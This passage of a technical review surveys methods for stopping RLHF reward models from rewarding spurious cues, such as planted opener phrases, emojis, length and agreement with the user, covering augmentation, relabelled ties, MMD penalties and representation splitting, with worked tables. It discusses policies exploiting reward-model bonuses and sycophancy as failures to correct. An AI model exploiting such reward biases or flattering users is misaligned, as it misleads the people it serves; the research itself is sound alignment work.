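Deleting every pair that contains a spurious feature lowers accuracy, and it works only for features someone has thought to look for. Several groups have instead kept the original pairs and added new ones in which the feature does not predict the label. Another approach keeps the texts unchanged and reverses some of the labels.

### Borrowed answers

Liu and colleagues introduced the robust reward model, now a common baseline, in 2024. In their causal graph, an artifact such as a stock phrase depends only on the two answers, while quality also depends on the prompt. This suggests two ways to separate them. The first is to keep both answers and change the prompt, which leaves the artifact in place but changes which answer is better. The second is to keep a good answer and replace the answer it is compared with, so that the artifact changes but the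 label doesn't.

Both operations need only the existing data. For each prompt, the method takes the chosen and rejected answers and adds the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts picked at random, which makes six answers. Three rules then label the pairs:

- Two answers written for the prompt keep their original label.
- An answer written for the prompt beats a borrowed one.
- Two borrowed answers tie, so the reward model should give each a 50% chance of winning.

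Each original pair therefore yields eight pairs that compare the prompt's own answer with a borrowed one, and six ties. The second rule also ranks a rejected answer above a borrowed one, on the assumption that a rejected answer is still an acceptable reply to its own prompt.

The rules weaken a planted cue even if no one knows it exists. Suppose the experimenter adds a phrase to 10% of chosen answers and no rejected ones, as in design (c) of the first section. The table counts the pairs in which exactly one answer has the phrase, per 1,000 original pairs.

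| Type of pair | Phrase on the winner | Phrase on the loser | Phrase on one of two tied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Own answer against borrowed answer | 380 | 380 | 0 |
| Two borrowed answers | 0 | 0 | 580 |
| Total | 480 | 380 | 580 |

If each tie counts as half a win, the phrase wins 770 of the 1,440 pairs in the enlarged data. Its cue strength, which had no finite value in the original pairs, is now 0.14. The same balancing applies to length, bold type and any other property that depends only on the answer.

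Most of the new pairs teach little, because a borrowed answer is usually easy to recognise as off-topic. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept only those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. For a tie, this means a preference of at least 70 to 30, or a score gap of at least 0.85. A reward model with a large bonus for the phrase makes such errors on ties that contain it, so the filter tends to keep the pairs that correct the bonus. About a third of the checked pairs passed, and the final training set had 2.4 million pairs, including the original 700,000.

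According to their Proposition 3.2, training on the enlarged data removes any causal link from artifact to label. But the proof considers only the added pairs, and in the original pairs the answer containing the phrase is still always preferred. A reward model receives the prompt along with the answer, so it can recognise an answer borrowed from another prompt. It could therefore fit every pair by rewarding the phrase only when both answers address the prompt. Only an experiment can show whether a network learns this narrow rule or gives the phrase the same value in every pair.

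### The planted phrase under best-of-n selection

Liu and colleagues ran such an experiment by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers. They trained an ordinary and a robust reward model on the altered data, both starting from the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9b-it. The unmodified Gemma model then wrote 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt. The researchers added the phrase to each answer with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. All the candidates addressed the prompt, so the experiment would have revealed a bonus that the phrase earned only in such answers.

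The researchers plotted how often the selected answer had the phrase. For a phrase in 5% of the samples, the first section gives the share expected if the reward model ignores the phrase and the ceiling if it always ranks answers with the phrase first. The table gives both values for the other rates. The ceiling is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate of the phrase and n is the number of samples the reward model chooses from.

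| Samples with the phrase | Selected, no reliance | Ceiling, best of 8 | Ceiling, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

The robust reward model was less affected by the phrase than the ordinary one at both sample sizes. The most informative setting is best-of-64 at a 5% rate, where the two reference values are 91 points apart. A curve below the no-reliance value would mean the repair had created a penalty for the phrase. The researchers got the same result when they put 10% of the chosen answers in bold type, appended an emoji to 10%, and tested for the emoji.

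The test measures only selection, because the researchers added the phrase to the samples by hand and the policy never had to find it. They also did not train a policy against either reward model on the planted data. PPO might still exploit a reduced bonus over many updates.

### General accuracy, and a loss on reasoning

On ordinary data with no planted phrase, the added pairs helped in some categories of RewardBench and hurt in others.

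| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.77% | 51.54% | 78.54% | 94.58% | 80.61% |
| Robust | 96.51% | 65.57% | 83.90% | 90.62% | 84.15% |

The hard chat category, where the worse answer often looks better, improved by 14 points, but the error rate on reasoning rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and code less, so removing them helps less. That reasoning accounts for a lack of improvement better than for a decline. Another possible cause is that none of the added pairs, which make up about 70% of the training set, tests which of two on-topic solutions is correct.

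DPO policies trained with the two reward models differed mainly in length, with the average answer falling from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, or from 33.5% to 52.5% after correcting for length. The ties contributed little, since a reward model trained without them gave a length-corrected win rate of 51.7%.

Liu and colleagues also point out a safety risk. The rules treat some qualities as artifacts because they do not depend on the prompt. As a result, a harmful rejected answer beats an off-topic one, and two borrowed answers tie even if only one is harmful. The researchers propose filtering the new pairs with a separate safety model.

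### Why borrowed answers do not reach agreement

The added pairs cannot balance agreement with the user, because this causal graph does not treat it as an artifact. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and guesses Sydney. A borrowed answer about baking bread neither accepts nor rejects the guess. No added pair compares an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user, so the added pairs don't change what the reward model learns about agreement from the original pairs.

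By contrast, the added pairs would lower the bonus for a stock phrase of agreement, because borrowed answers in Wang and colleagues' data would often open with "Yes, you are right." The bonus for matching the user's guess would remain, so a test that counted only the phrase would overstate the repair.

Ties between on-topic answers also do not help when the claim is factual, because an answer that corrects a false claim is better than one that accepts it. The reward model needs counterexamples, which an experimenter could make by copying a pair, changing the user's guess in the prompt from Canberra to Sydney, and keeping both answers and the label. The chosen answer agrees with the user in the original and corrects the user in the copy. The agreeing answer would then be chosen in half of the pairs, and every label would still be right. Liu and colleagues also keep the answers and change the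 prompt, but here the new prompt differs only in the guess.

### Naming what makes an answer good

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes Crome, a method that requires a list of the features that should matter. A large language model, called the oracle, lists these causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and then rewrites answers one attribute at a time. For example, it might insert errors into a good answer while changing as little else as possible, or make a poor answer more accurate. The better version becomes the chosen answer in a new pair, called a causal augmentation.

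Such rewrites can introduce cues of their own. Correcting or completing an answer often makes it longer, so the preferred answer also tends to be the longer one. Crome counters this with neutral augmentations, which attach the same two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie because neither is relevant. It does the same with pairs from the original data. The training loss adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the original and causal pairs to a loss on the neutral pairs that is lowest when the two scores are equal. As in the robust reward model, a filter keeps a new pair only if an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain about it.

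A theorem supports the claim that nobody has to list the spurious features. In a simplified model with yes-or-no attributes, the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. Going from 100 features to 10,000 doubles the logarithm, so keeping one term of the error bound the same takes about twice as many pairs. The theorem assumes that each rewrite changes one causal attribute and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The length example breaks this assumption, so the neutral pairs matter in practice.

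The researchers trained on UltraFeedback with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for pairwise reward models built from Gemma-2-9B-IT.

| Reward model | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% | 81.22% |
| Robust (Liu and colleagues' method) | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% | 82.54% |
| Crome | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% | 87.84% |

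Here the robust reward model improved slightly on reasoning and lost nearly three points on safety, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' own result, so its side effects depend on the training data. Crome's largest gains were on safety and reasoning, where an oracle can make a clear change by inserting a harmful instruction or a wrong step. With Bradley-Terry models, which score each answer separately, Crome still had the best average but trailed the robust model on hard chat, at 65.8% against 69.2%.

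Srivastava and colleagues tested robustness on reWordBench, which alters test answers in 23 ways that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. They reconstructed the benchmark because its makers had not released it. Crome was the most accurate model on 21 of the 23 alterations. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for the robust reward model, so most of its advantage comes from already being more accurate on RewardBench. With the weaker, open-weight Gemma-3-27B-IT as the oracle, average accuracy on reWordBench was 60.0% for the ordinary model, 64.7% for the robust one and 67.9% for Crome.

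Adding neutral pairs to causal pairs improved results in every variant tested. Moving answers to an unrelated question gave the highest RewardBench score. Rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content, while keeping its own style, gave the highest reWordBench score.

These tests show how well Crome resists changes made at test time, but not how well it resists a cue of known strength in the training labels, because the researchers planted none. Crome can partly correct a preference for agreement, since rewriting an answer to be less factual creates a pair in which the accurate answer is preferred. Such pairs discourage flattery only when the prompt contains a mistaken claim.

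### Searching for the reward model's own errors

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that needs no list of good or bad features. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model. A policy trained to behave well then writes an answer one token at a time, choosing whichever of its most likely tokens keeps the reward lowest. The result should be a good answer with a low score. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, does the opposite and writes bad answers with high scores. The researchers run this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, keep the answers that reverse the reward model's ranking, and retrain the model with the correct labels.

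REFORM adds few training pairs. It expanded one set of 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while the robust reward model used 340,296. Both were tested on answers that another language model had altered by padding them or by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. The REFORM reward model lost less accuracy on average than the robust one, although it did slightly worse on capitals. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

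The search should find a planted phrase if the policy gives its words some probability. It would probably find a plausible opening such as "Sure, here is the response:" but miss a row of blue diamonds. The method also assumes that one policy writes good answers and the other writes bad ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used the generated answers without human labelling, though they suggest adding it.

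### Why randomly labelled ties reduce reliance

If the developer already knows the feature, the most direct remedy is to add pairs whose two answers are equally good and differ only in that feature. A coin toss decides which one counts as chosen. The labels then say nothing about whether the feature is good, but the reward model pays for any score gap it creates. If the gap on a tie is m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

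−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero, and it reaches 1.13 when m is 2.

The effect on the linear theory is easy to calculate. Let t be the number of ties per ordinary pair and u the average squared difference in the spurious feature within a tie. The weight on the spurious feature becomes

w_s = 2 (v_c·m_s − k·m_c) / (v_c·v_s − k² + t·v_c·u).

The ties add a term to the denominator and leave the numerator, which contains the mean difference and the leakage, unchanged. They therefore shrink the weight towards zero without changing its sign. In the earlier example of a reward model that measures quality with a large random error, the weight on length was 0.11. With as many ties as ordinary pairs and u equal to 1, it falls to 0.05. The weight on quality rises from 0.17 to 0.19 because the model can no longer rely as much on length to make up for its errors in measuring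 quality.

The same calculation shows that no finite number of randomly labelled ties brings the best bonus for the phrase to zero. Suppose a reward model scores only the phrase and is trained on 100 pairs from design (a), in which the phrase marks the chosen answer 80% of the time. Adding 100 ties lowers the best bonus from 1.39 to 0.62, and adding 1,000 lowers it to 0.11.

In the robust reward model's ties, by contrast, the two answers may differ in content as well as style. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not cover such pairs, because training on them also changes the weights on the features that should count.

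### Selecting the ties that matter most

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues ask which ties to use when there is room for only some of them. They define reliance as the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score gap between two answers, and call it E. Adding tie j with a small weight lowers E in proportion to the tie's influence,

A_j = (β / 2N) × tanh(m_j / 2) × ⟨∇E, K⁻¹ d_j⟩.

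N is the number of ordinary pairs, m_j is the gap between the scores that the already trained model gives the two answers in the tie, and d_j lists the differences in their spurious features. ∇E is the direction in which reliance on those features grows fastest, and K measures how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the spurious weights. The tanh term is the strength of the tie's push on those weights, and it is zero if the model already scores the two answers equally. The last term measures whether the push reduces that reliance.

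Training on ties can also increase a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose a model greatly overvalues large hotel lobbies and slightly overvalues new buildings, and it is trained on a tie between an old hotel with a large lobby and a new one with a small lobby. The model prefers the hotel with the large lobby, so training lowers the weight on lobbies but raises the weight on new buildings. Total reliance on the two features could rise, depending on the sizes of the two changes.

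The researchers tested the formula on a linear model with ten core and ten spurious features. They added single ties, retrained, and compared the change in reliance with the formula's prediction. The error was 4.2%, and the predicted sign was right for 99.8% of ties. The influences of different ties add up only approximately, because training on one tie shrinks the score gap on similar ones.

Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of computation and requires a separate set of ties for estimating ∇E. A simpler method is to rank ties by the size of their score gap, m, which requires only the trained model's scores. If the spurious differences within ties follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same pattern as in ordinary pairs, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 would then have about twelve times the expected influence of a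 tie with a gap of 0.5. Liu and colleagues' filter similarly favors large gaps, keeping ties with a gap of at least 0.85.

The researchers tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a version of the hotel task and the blue-diamond task described earlier. In the hotel task, seven irrelevant details matched the hotel's quality with probability 85% and were otherwise random. To make ties, they copied another hotel's details into the winner's description in the hotel task and removed all diamonds from the safe answer in the diamond task. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The table shows average accuracy over three runs when the cue is reversed and when it is uninformative.

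| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, uninformative | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without any ties, the hotel model was right on 30.5% of reversed pairs. The simpler rule did as well as the full influence calculation on hotels and better on emojis. A model that had learned to penalize diamonds would also do well on the reversed test, so the uninformative test is needed to rule this out. Accuracy rose on both tests, so the ties reduced the reliance on the cue rather than just reversing it. The emoji model still did worse with the cue reversed after all 2,000 ties, so some reliance remained. Its accuracy on data like the training set fell from 96.1% to 92.6% because it relied less on a cue that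 worked there, while the hotel model's accuracy on such data did not fall.

A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model relied on the hotel details even more, with only 12.7% accuracy on reversed pairs before any ties were added. Its accuracy rose to 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with 500 selected ones, in one run each.

Selecting ties saves less than these figures suggest, because the developer must still build the whole pool and train a model on the ordinary pairs before ranking the ties. Using every tie also gave the best accuracy in both tasks. The saving comes in the final training run, which uses 500 ties instead of 2,000 alongside 5,000 ordinary pairs. It would matter more with a much larger pool.

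The ties also worked properly only when training started again from the original model. When the researchers instead continued training the model that had already learned the cue, accuracy on uninformative hotels rose to 86.9% with the full pool, but the average squared score gap on held-out ties grew from 27.4 to 32.8, compared with 0.48 after fresh training. The continued model's scores still changed with the irrelevant details, so a policy trained against these scores could still exploit those details, although the researchers did not test this.

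### Labels calibrated to cancel the cue

Yamamoto and Kawahara relabel ties that are already in the data. In the fact-recall data described earlier, the model itself wrote the rejected answer, and a judge model scores whether that answer's facts are right. If they are wrong, the pair keeps its label. If they are right, the two answers differ only in style, and the method reverses the label so that the model's own answer becomes the chosen one.

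Weighting the reversed pairs by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, makes the two groups' effects on style cancel. If p is one third, the weight is one half. The pairs with a factual difference then push towards the reference style with strength 1/3, and the reversed pairs push against it with strength 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. This assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair, and it holds exactly only at the start of training.

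On closed-book questions about long stories, the model scored 56.2% before preference training and at most about 56.8% after ordinary DPO in any setting tried. Style-debiased DPO reached 59.2% in the main run and averaged 58.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Dropping all pairs with a correct rejected answer instead gave 55.8%, so the gain comes from the reversed labels. On a test of facts that change over time, where about 85% of pairs differed only in style, accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after ordinary DPO and 98.2% after the debiased version, in a single run each.

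In 100 pairs from design (a), the planted phrase is on the chosen answer 80 times and on the rejected one 20 times. Adding 60 ties with calibrated labels, which here always mark the answer with the phrase as rejected, makes the count 80 to 80, and the best bonus for the phrase is zero. Adding 60 randomly labelled ties instead makes the count 110 to 50, and the best bonus is 0.79.

Calibration can make a reward model penalize the cue on some prompts if the cue's link to the chosen answer varies. Suppose the phrase marks the chosen answer 95% of the time on one type of prompt and 65% on another, which averages to 80%. With 60 calibrated ties for every 100 pairs of each type, a reward model that can tell the prompts apart learns a bonus of 0.38 on the first type and a penalty of 0.38 on the second. Randomly labeling the ties instead would leave bonuses of 1.27 and 0.38, so the model would rely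 more on the phrase but never penalize it. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that random labels are more robust to uneven styles and that their own method does not remove correlation leakage. They have not compared the two methods on the same data.

Reversed labels can also cause unwanted behavior. In early runs the model lost the ability to end its answers and repeated itself, because reversing the label on most pairs lowered the probability of the end-of-text token that followed every reference answer. Excluding that token from the loss fixed the collapse, but 14% of the final model's answers still repeated until they reached the length limit.

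### Pairs that differ in length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) apply the idea to length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They generate counterfactual pairs of answers that separate content quality from verbosity, and train the reward model on them. Moya and colleagues count this method among the closest to their own, and note that it keeps many of its added pairs even after filtering.

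The difficulty is again that changing an answer's length usually changes its content. If a longer version adds a useful explanation and the pair is labeled a tie, training teaches the reward model to ignore the explanation too. The ties that would correct the reward model most are also the hardest to build. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points per 100 words. Versions of 100 and 300 words then differ by 0.4 points, and versions of 100 and 1,100 words differ by 2 points. By the rule for expected influence, the second tie has about 19 times the influence of the first, but an answer that is 1,000 words longer rarely has the same content.

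### What the developer has to know in advance

| Method | What the developer must supply | Features it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Robust reward model (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing beyond the preference pairs | Properties of the answer alone |
| REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Policies that write clearly good and clearly bad answers | Errors that those policies can produce |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | An oracle that names and rewrites quality attributes | Features that vary in its rewrites or in the original pairs |
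| Style-debiased DPO (Yamamoto and Kawahara) | A judge of whether two answers state the same facts | Style differences shared by all pairs |
| Length pairs (Kim and colleagues) | Versions of an answer that separate content from length | Length |
| Selected ties (Moya and colleagues) | The feature, and an edit that changes nothing else | The feature named |

The strongest evidence that a repair removes a planted cue comes from the method that requires the most knowledge of the cue. Moya and colleagues knew the feature, could edit it exactly, and measured the result with the cue reversed. The robust reward model passed a test with planted cues, and its training didn't require identifying them, but the test covered only selection and used only a phrase and an emoji as cues. REFORM, Crome and style-debiased DPO have shown gains mainly on natural data or on changes made at test time, where the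 strength of the original cue is unknown.

Moya and colleagues suggest using ties after a problem has appeared. If a trained model writes answers that are too long, the developer can identify length as the feature, build ties that vary in length, rank them with that same model and retrain. The developer would first need a test to reveal a habit that is hard to notice, such as the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues produced with almost no visible agreement in the data. Correcting this sycophancy would also require counterexamples instead of ties, because accepting a user's false objection is never as good as standing by a correct answer.

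## Repairs that change the reward model or its loss

Other repairs leave the training pairs as they are and change the reward model's structure, its loss or the use of its scores. As the theory section showed, a phrase inserted according to the label helps predict the label, so a larger network or longer training does not remove the bonus for it. Added pairs avoid this difficulty, but these repairs have to supply something that the labels lack, such as the name of the feature, a limit on how much the model retains about each answer, or examples of its mistakes.

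### Penalising differences between groups of answers

Wang and colleagues start from a named feature, such as the phrase "Yes, you are right." or the length of an answer. They want counterfactual invariance, but testing for it directly requires two versions of each answer that differ only in the feature. They instead require the scores to be statistically independent of the feature, a condition they can measure on ordinary data. If the feature is a phrase, answers with and without it should have the same distribution of scores.

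Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. Pick a function, average it over the scores in each group, and square the difference between the two averages. The squared MMD is the largest value that any function in a chosen family can produce. If a Gaussian kernel defines the family, the largest value has a simple formula:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b), with k(u, v) = e^(−(u − v)²/2s²).

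Here a and a′ are scores from the first group, b and b′ are scores from the second, and s sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. With s = 1, the formula gives 1.24 if every answer scores 0 without the phrase and 1.39 with it. It gives 0.35 if every answer without the phrase scores 0, while half of those with it score 1 and half score −1, because the spreads differ even though the averages are equal.

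Length takes too many values for a comparison of two groups. Wang and colleagues sort the answers into M bins by length and add up the MMD for every pair of bins. The full loss is

loss = −average log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In one passage they apply the penalty to the network's internal representation of the answer instead of to the score, which is a stricter requirement. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bins for length. With 30 bins there are 435 pairs of bins to compare, and a batch of 128 preference pairs puts only eight or nine answers in the average bin, so each comparison rests on little data.

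### Independence and invariance

Independence compares groups of different answers, whereas invariance compares two versions of the same answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition for invariance. A reward model can be independent of a feature and still rely on it, as can happen in one of their tasks, where a model labels reviews as positive or negative. Suppose the reward model gives "positive" 1 point and "negative" 0 points when a review mentions food, and does the reverse for all other reviews. In both groups, half of the scores are 1 and half are 0, so the MMD is zero. Yet the reward model ignores the review's sentiment, and adding a mention of food reverses its ranking of the two answers.

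Independence is necessary only if the feature is unrelated to quality in the data. That assumption fails in the planted-agreement data, where the phrase is on the chosen answer in 80% of pairs. Suppose a reward model ignores the phrase and gives every chosen answer 1 point and every rejected answer 0. Answers with the phrase then average 0.8 and the others average 0.2, so the model is penalized even though it doesn't rely on the phrase. To make the two averages equal, it would have to subtract 0.6 points from every answer that contains the phrase.

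Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which computes the penalty separately among the chosen answers and among the rejected ones. The model that ignores the phrase is no longer penalized, because chosen answers score 1 with or without the phrase. This version suits planted data because the phrase was added according to the label and is otherwise distributed at random. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, credit earlier work by Veitch and colleagues with the point that the right penalty depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. In ordinary preference data, the judge reads the text before choosing a label, so the text causes the label. If better answers also tend to be longer in such data, both versions would penalize even a reward model that measures quality perfectly.

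### Results on planted agreement

With the ordinary reward model, all 50 of the policy's answers began with the phrase on 92.67% of test prompts. This fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one, averaged over three PPO runs. The ranking fits the argument above, since only the conditional penalty is compatible with ignoring the phrase.

These percentages are hard to convert into a frequency for the phrase. If the phrase were equally common on every prompt, 62.64% would correspond to 99.1% of answers and 19.78% to 96.8%. But the policy might instead always use the phrase on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. After the stronger repair, the phrase could appear in about 20% to 98% of answers. If the starting policy used the phrase in 80% of its answers to every prompt, even the repaired reward model raised its frequency on some prompts.

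The penalty also applies only to the phrase, so it does not reduce a bonus for matching the user's guess. Wang and colleagues selected λ from eight values between 0 and 10. If they chose the value that gave the lowest final percentage, the results somewhat overstate how well the penalty works.

### Concepts planted in reviews

The review task is a second test that plants a spurious feature and continues through policy training. It uses restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB and shoe reviews from Amazon, each labeled for three concepts, such as price, service and food on Yelp. The researchers changed each dataset so that every positive review mentioned one chosen concept. In the food version, for example, reviews that did not mention food were always negative. The correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one. The researchers then trained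 a Llama-3 8B model by imitation, trained the reward models, and ran PPO.

The concept is in the prompt, which both answers in a pair share, so a simple bonus for the concept would cancel out. A reward model can exploit the concept only by linking it to an answer, favouring "positive" when the concept is present.

The table averages results over the three concepts in each dataset. The bias score is positive if the policy leans towards "positive" when the concept is present and negative if it leans the other way. The last column averages the score's absolute value.

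| Reviews | Reward model | Accuracy, concept absent | Accuracy, concept present | Average size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Ordinary | 69.0% | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Unconditional penalty | 97.2% | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional penalty | 98.1% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Unconditional penalty | 87.9% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Conditional penalty | 60.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |
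| Amazon | Ordinary | 59.5% | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Amazon | Unconditional penalty | 58.3% | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon | Conditional penalty | 84.2% | 82.4% | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty gave the smallest average bias on all three datasets, but on IMDB it also greatly reduced accuracy. For reviews that mentioned music, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 55.7%, which is close to chance if the two labels are equally common. A policy that picks labels at random has little bias towards any concept, so the lower bias on IMDB may partly reflect a reduced ability to judge sentiment. The penalty may have been too heavy on IMDB, where the conditional λ was 0.3, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets.

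In the unconditional result on Amazon, the bias score seems to miss part of the policy's reliance on the concept "style". The score shrank from −10.2 to −1.5, but the policy's accuracy on reviews without the concept stayed at 38.3%, compared with 72.2% on reviews with it. A policy that ignored the concept would probably not have a 34-point gap in accuracy.

On Yelp, accuracy rose by nearly 30 points whether or not the concept was present. Removing one shortcut would be unlikely to raise accuracy that much in both cases. Wang and colleagues do not report the policy's accuracy before PPO, so the ordinary reward model may have damaged a policy that could already do the task.

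Neither version of the penalty was better everywhere. On ordinary preference data that mentioned people's age, gender or race, the researchers measured how much these attributes changed the trained policy's yes-or-no decisions. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. They also outline a DPO version that applies the same penalty to DPO's implicit reward, but they report no experiment with it.

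### ODIN and the separate length score

Lichang Chen and colleagues had already used the idea of naming the feature and separating it from quality in ODIN, published in 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, ODIN gives the reward model two linear output heads, one for length and one for content quality, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality head. The length head can account for the part of the labels that length explains, so the quality head doesn't have to. ODIN was an early response to reward models that scored long answers too highly, but it handles only one feature, which the developer chooses beforehand.

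Yang and colleagues later compared ODIN with the MMD penalty on mathematics problems, specifying length as the spurious feature for both. They sorted the chosen answers into bins by length and calculated the standard deviation of the average scores across the bins. It was 0.12 for ODIN, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.03 for their own method, CausalRM, which does not require the feature to be specified. Similar averages across the bins again show independence, not invariance, because each bin contains different solutions. Showing invariance would require scoring the same solution at two lengths.

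### Splitting the representation in two

An ordinary reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the embedding, and calculates the score from it with a single linear layer. CausalRM first maps the embedding to a "causal" part with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part with 512, then calculates the score from the causal part alone. Four extra loss terms are meant to send the right information to each part.

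Two of them limit how much information the parts carry. The network represents each part as a normal distribution, and the loss adds a penalty equal to that distribution's KL divergence from a standard normal. Keeping any detail about an answer moves the distribution away from the standard normal, which increases the penalty.

The third term comes from an adversarial head, a small extra layer trained to predict the preference label from the non-causal part. A gradient reversal layer sits between this head and the rest of the network. It leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. The head therefore gets better at predicting the label, while the layers beneath it learn to remove the information the head uses.

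The last term prevents a trivial solution, in which the network empties the non-causal part and discards much of what it read. A decoder has to reconstruct the original embedding from the two parts together, and the loss includes the squared error. The full objective is

loss = preference loss + 0.001 × KL(causal) + 0.001 × KL(non-causal) + 0.001 × reconstruction error − 0.05 × adversary's loss.

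The adversarial head itself minimises its own loss, and every other component minimises the total.

Nothing in this objective indicates which features are spurious. A planted phrase predicts the label, so the adversary should remove it from the non-causal part, and the reconstruction term should then favour keeping it in the causal part, where it raises the reward. Only the KL limit on the causal part works against this, and a phrase takes little information to encode relative to how well it predicts the label. Yang and colleagues prove that their method can recover the causal part up to an invertible transformation, but only under conditions on how the data vary and what stays invariant. If the phrase always has the same relation to the label in a single dataset, the method has no obvious basis for treating it as non-causal.

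### The planted opener

The experiment nevertheless favours CausalRM. Yang and colleagues first trained the starting model on dialogue in which 80% of assistant messages opened with "Sure, here is the response:". They then added the same opener to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in Anthropic's HH preference data. This is design (b) from the first section, with a cue strength of 2.77. In the test pairs, they added the opener to chosen and rejected answers alike with probability 0.3.

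The baselines included InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024. InfoRM passes the embedding through a narrow bottleneck with one KL penalty, which should leave only the information that predicts the preference. It amounts to CausalRM without the split into two parts. GoalRM, another baseline, adds a contrastive objective that helps separate preferred from rejected answers in the network's internal representation.

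Yang and colleagues say only that the test step adds the opener to chosen and rejected answers with that probability. This most naturally means a separate random draw for each answer. A single draw for each pair would put the opener on both answers or neither, so a bonus for it would cancel out. With separate draws, exactly one answer has the opener in 42% of pairs (see the first section), and that answer is the better one in half of those pairs. The last column of the table gives each model's resulting loss of accuracy.

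| Reward model | Accuracy, trained and tested on clean data | Accuracy, trained and tested with the opener | Change in points | Expected change if the model always followed the opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 | −8.7 |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 | −8.7 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 | −9.4 |

The ordinary reward model lost at least 2.7 points more than blind trust in the opener can explain, so it probably also learned less about quality. The gap could be larger because the model may not have followed the opener in every case. The Bradley-Terry gradient may explain why the model learned less. Once the opener has a bonus of 2.77, a pair in which only the chosen answer has it contributes a gradient scaled by 0.06 instead of 0.5. Such pairs make up 64% of the training set, and the model can learn little more from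 them about what makes an answer good. The altered starting model may also have contributed, since it had already learned to favour the opener.

On four other datasets not used in training, accuracy fell by an average of 5.8 points for the ordinary model, 2.5 for InfoRM and 1.1 for CausalRM. The ordinary model's clean accuracy on these datasets was only 59.7%, so it had less room to fall.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of CausalRM one at a time and repeated the test. Without the adversarial head, accuracy on the HH data fell from 70.6% to 67.3%, close to InfoRM's 66.8%. Removing the reconstruction term lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and removing the KL limit on the causal part lowered it by 0.5. That limit is the only term that should penalize storing the opener in the causal part. The small drop suggests it isn't the main source of protection on these data, although removing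 it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on the other datasets. Removing the KL limit on the non-causal part lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. With both limits removed, accuracy was 46.0%, below chance, so the other components depend on the limits to work at all.

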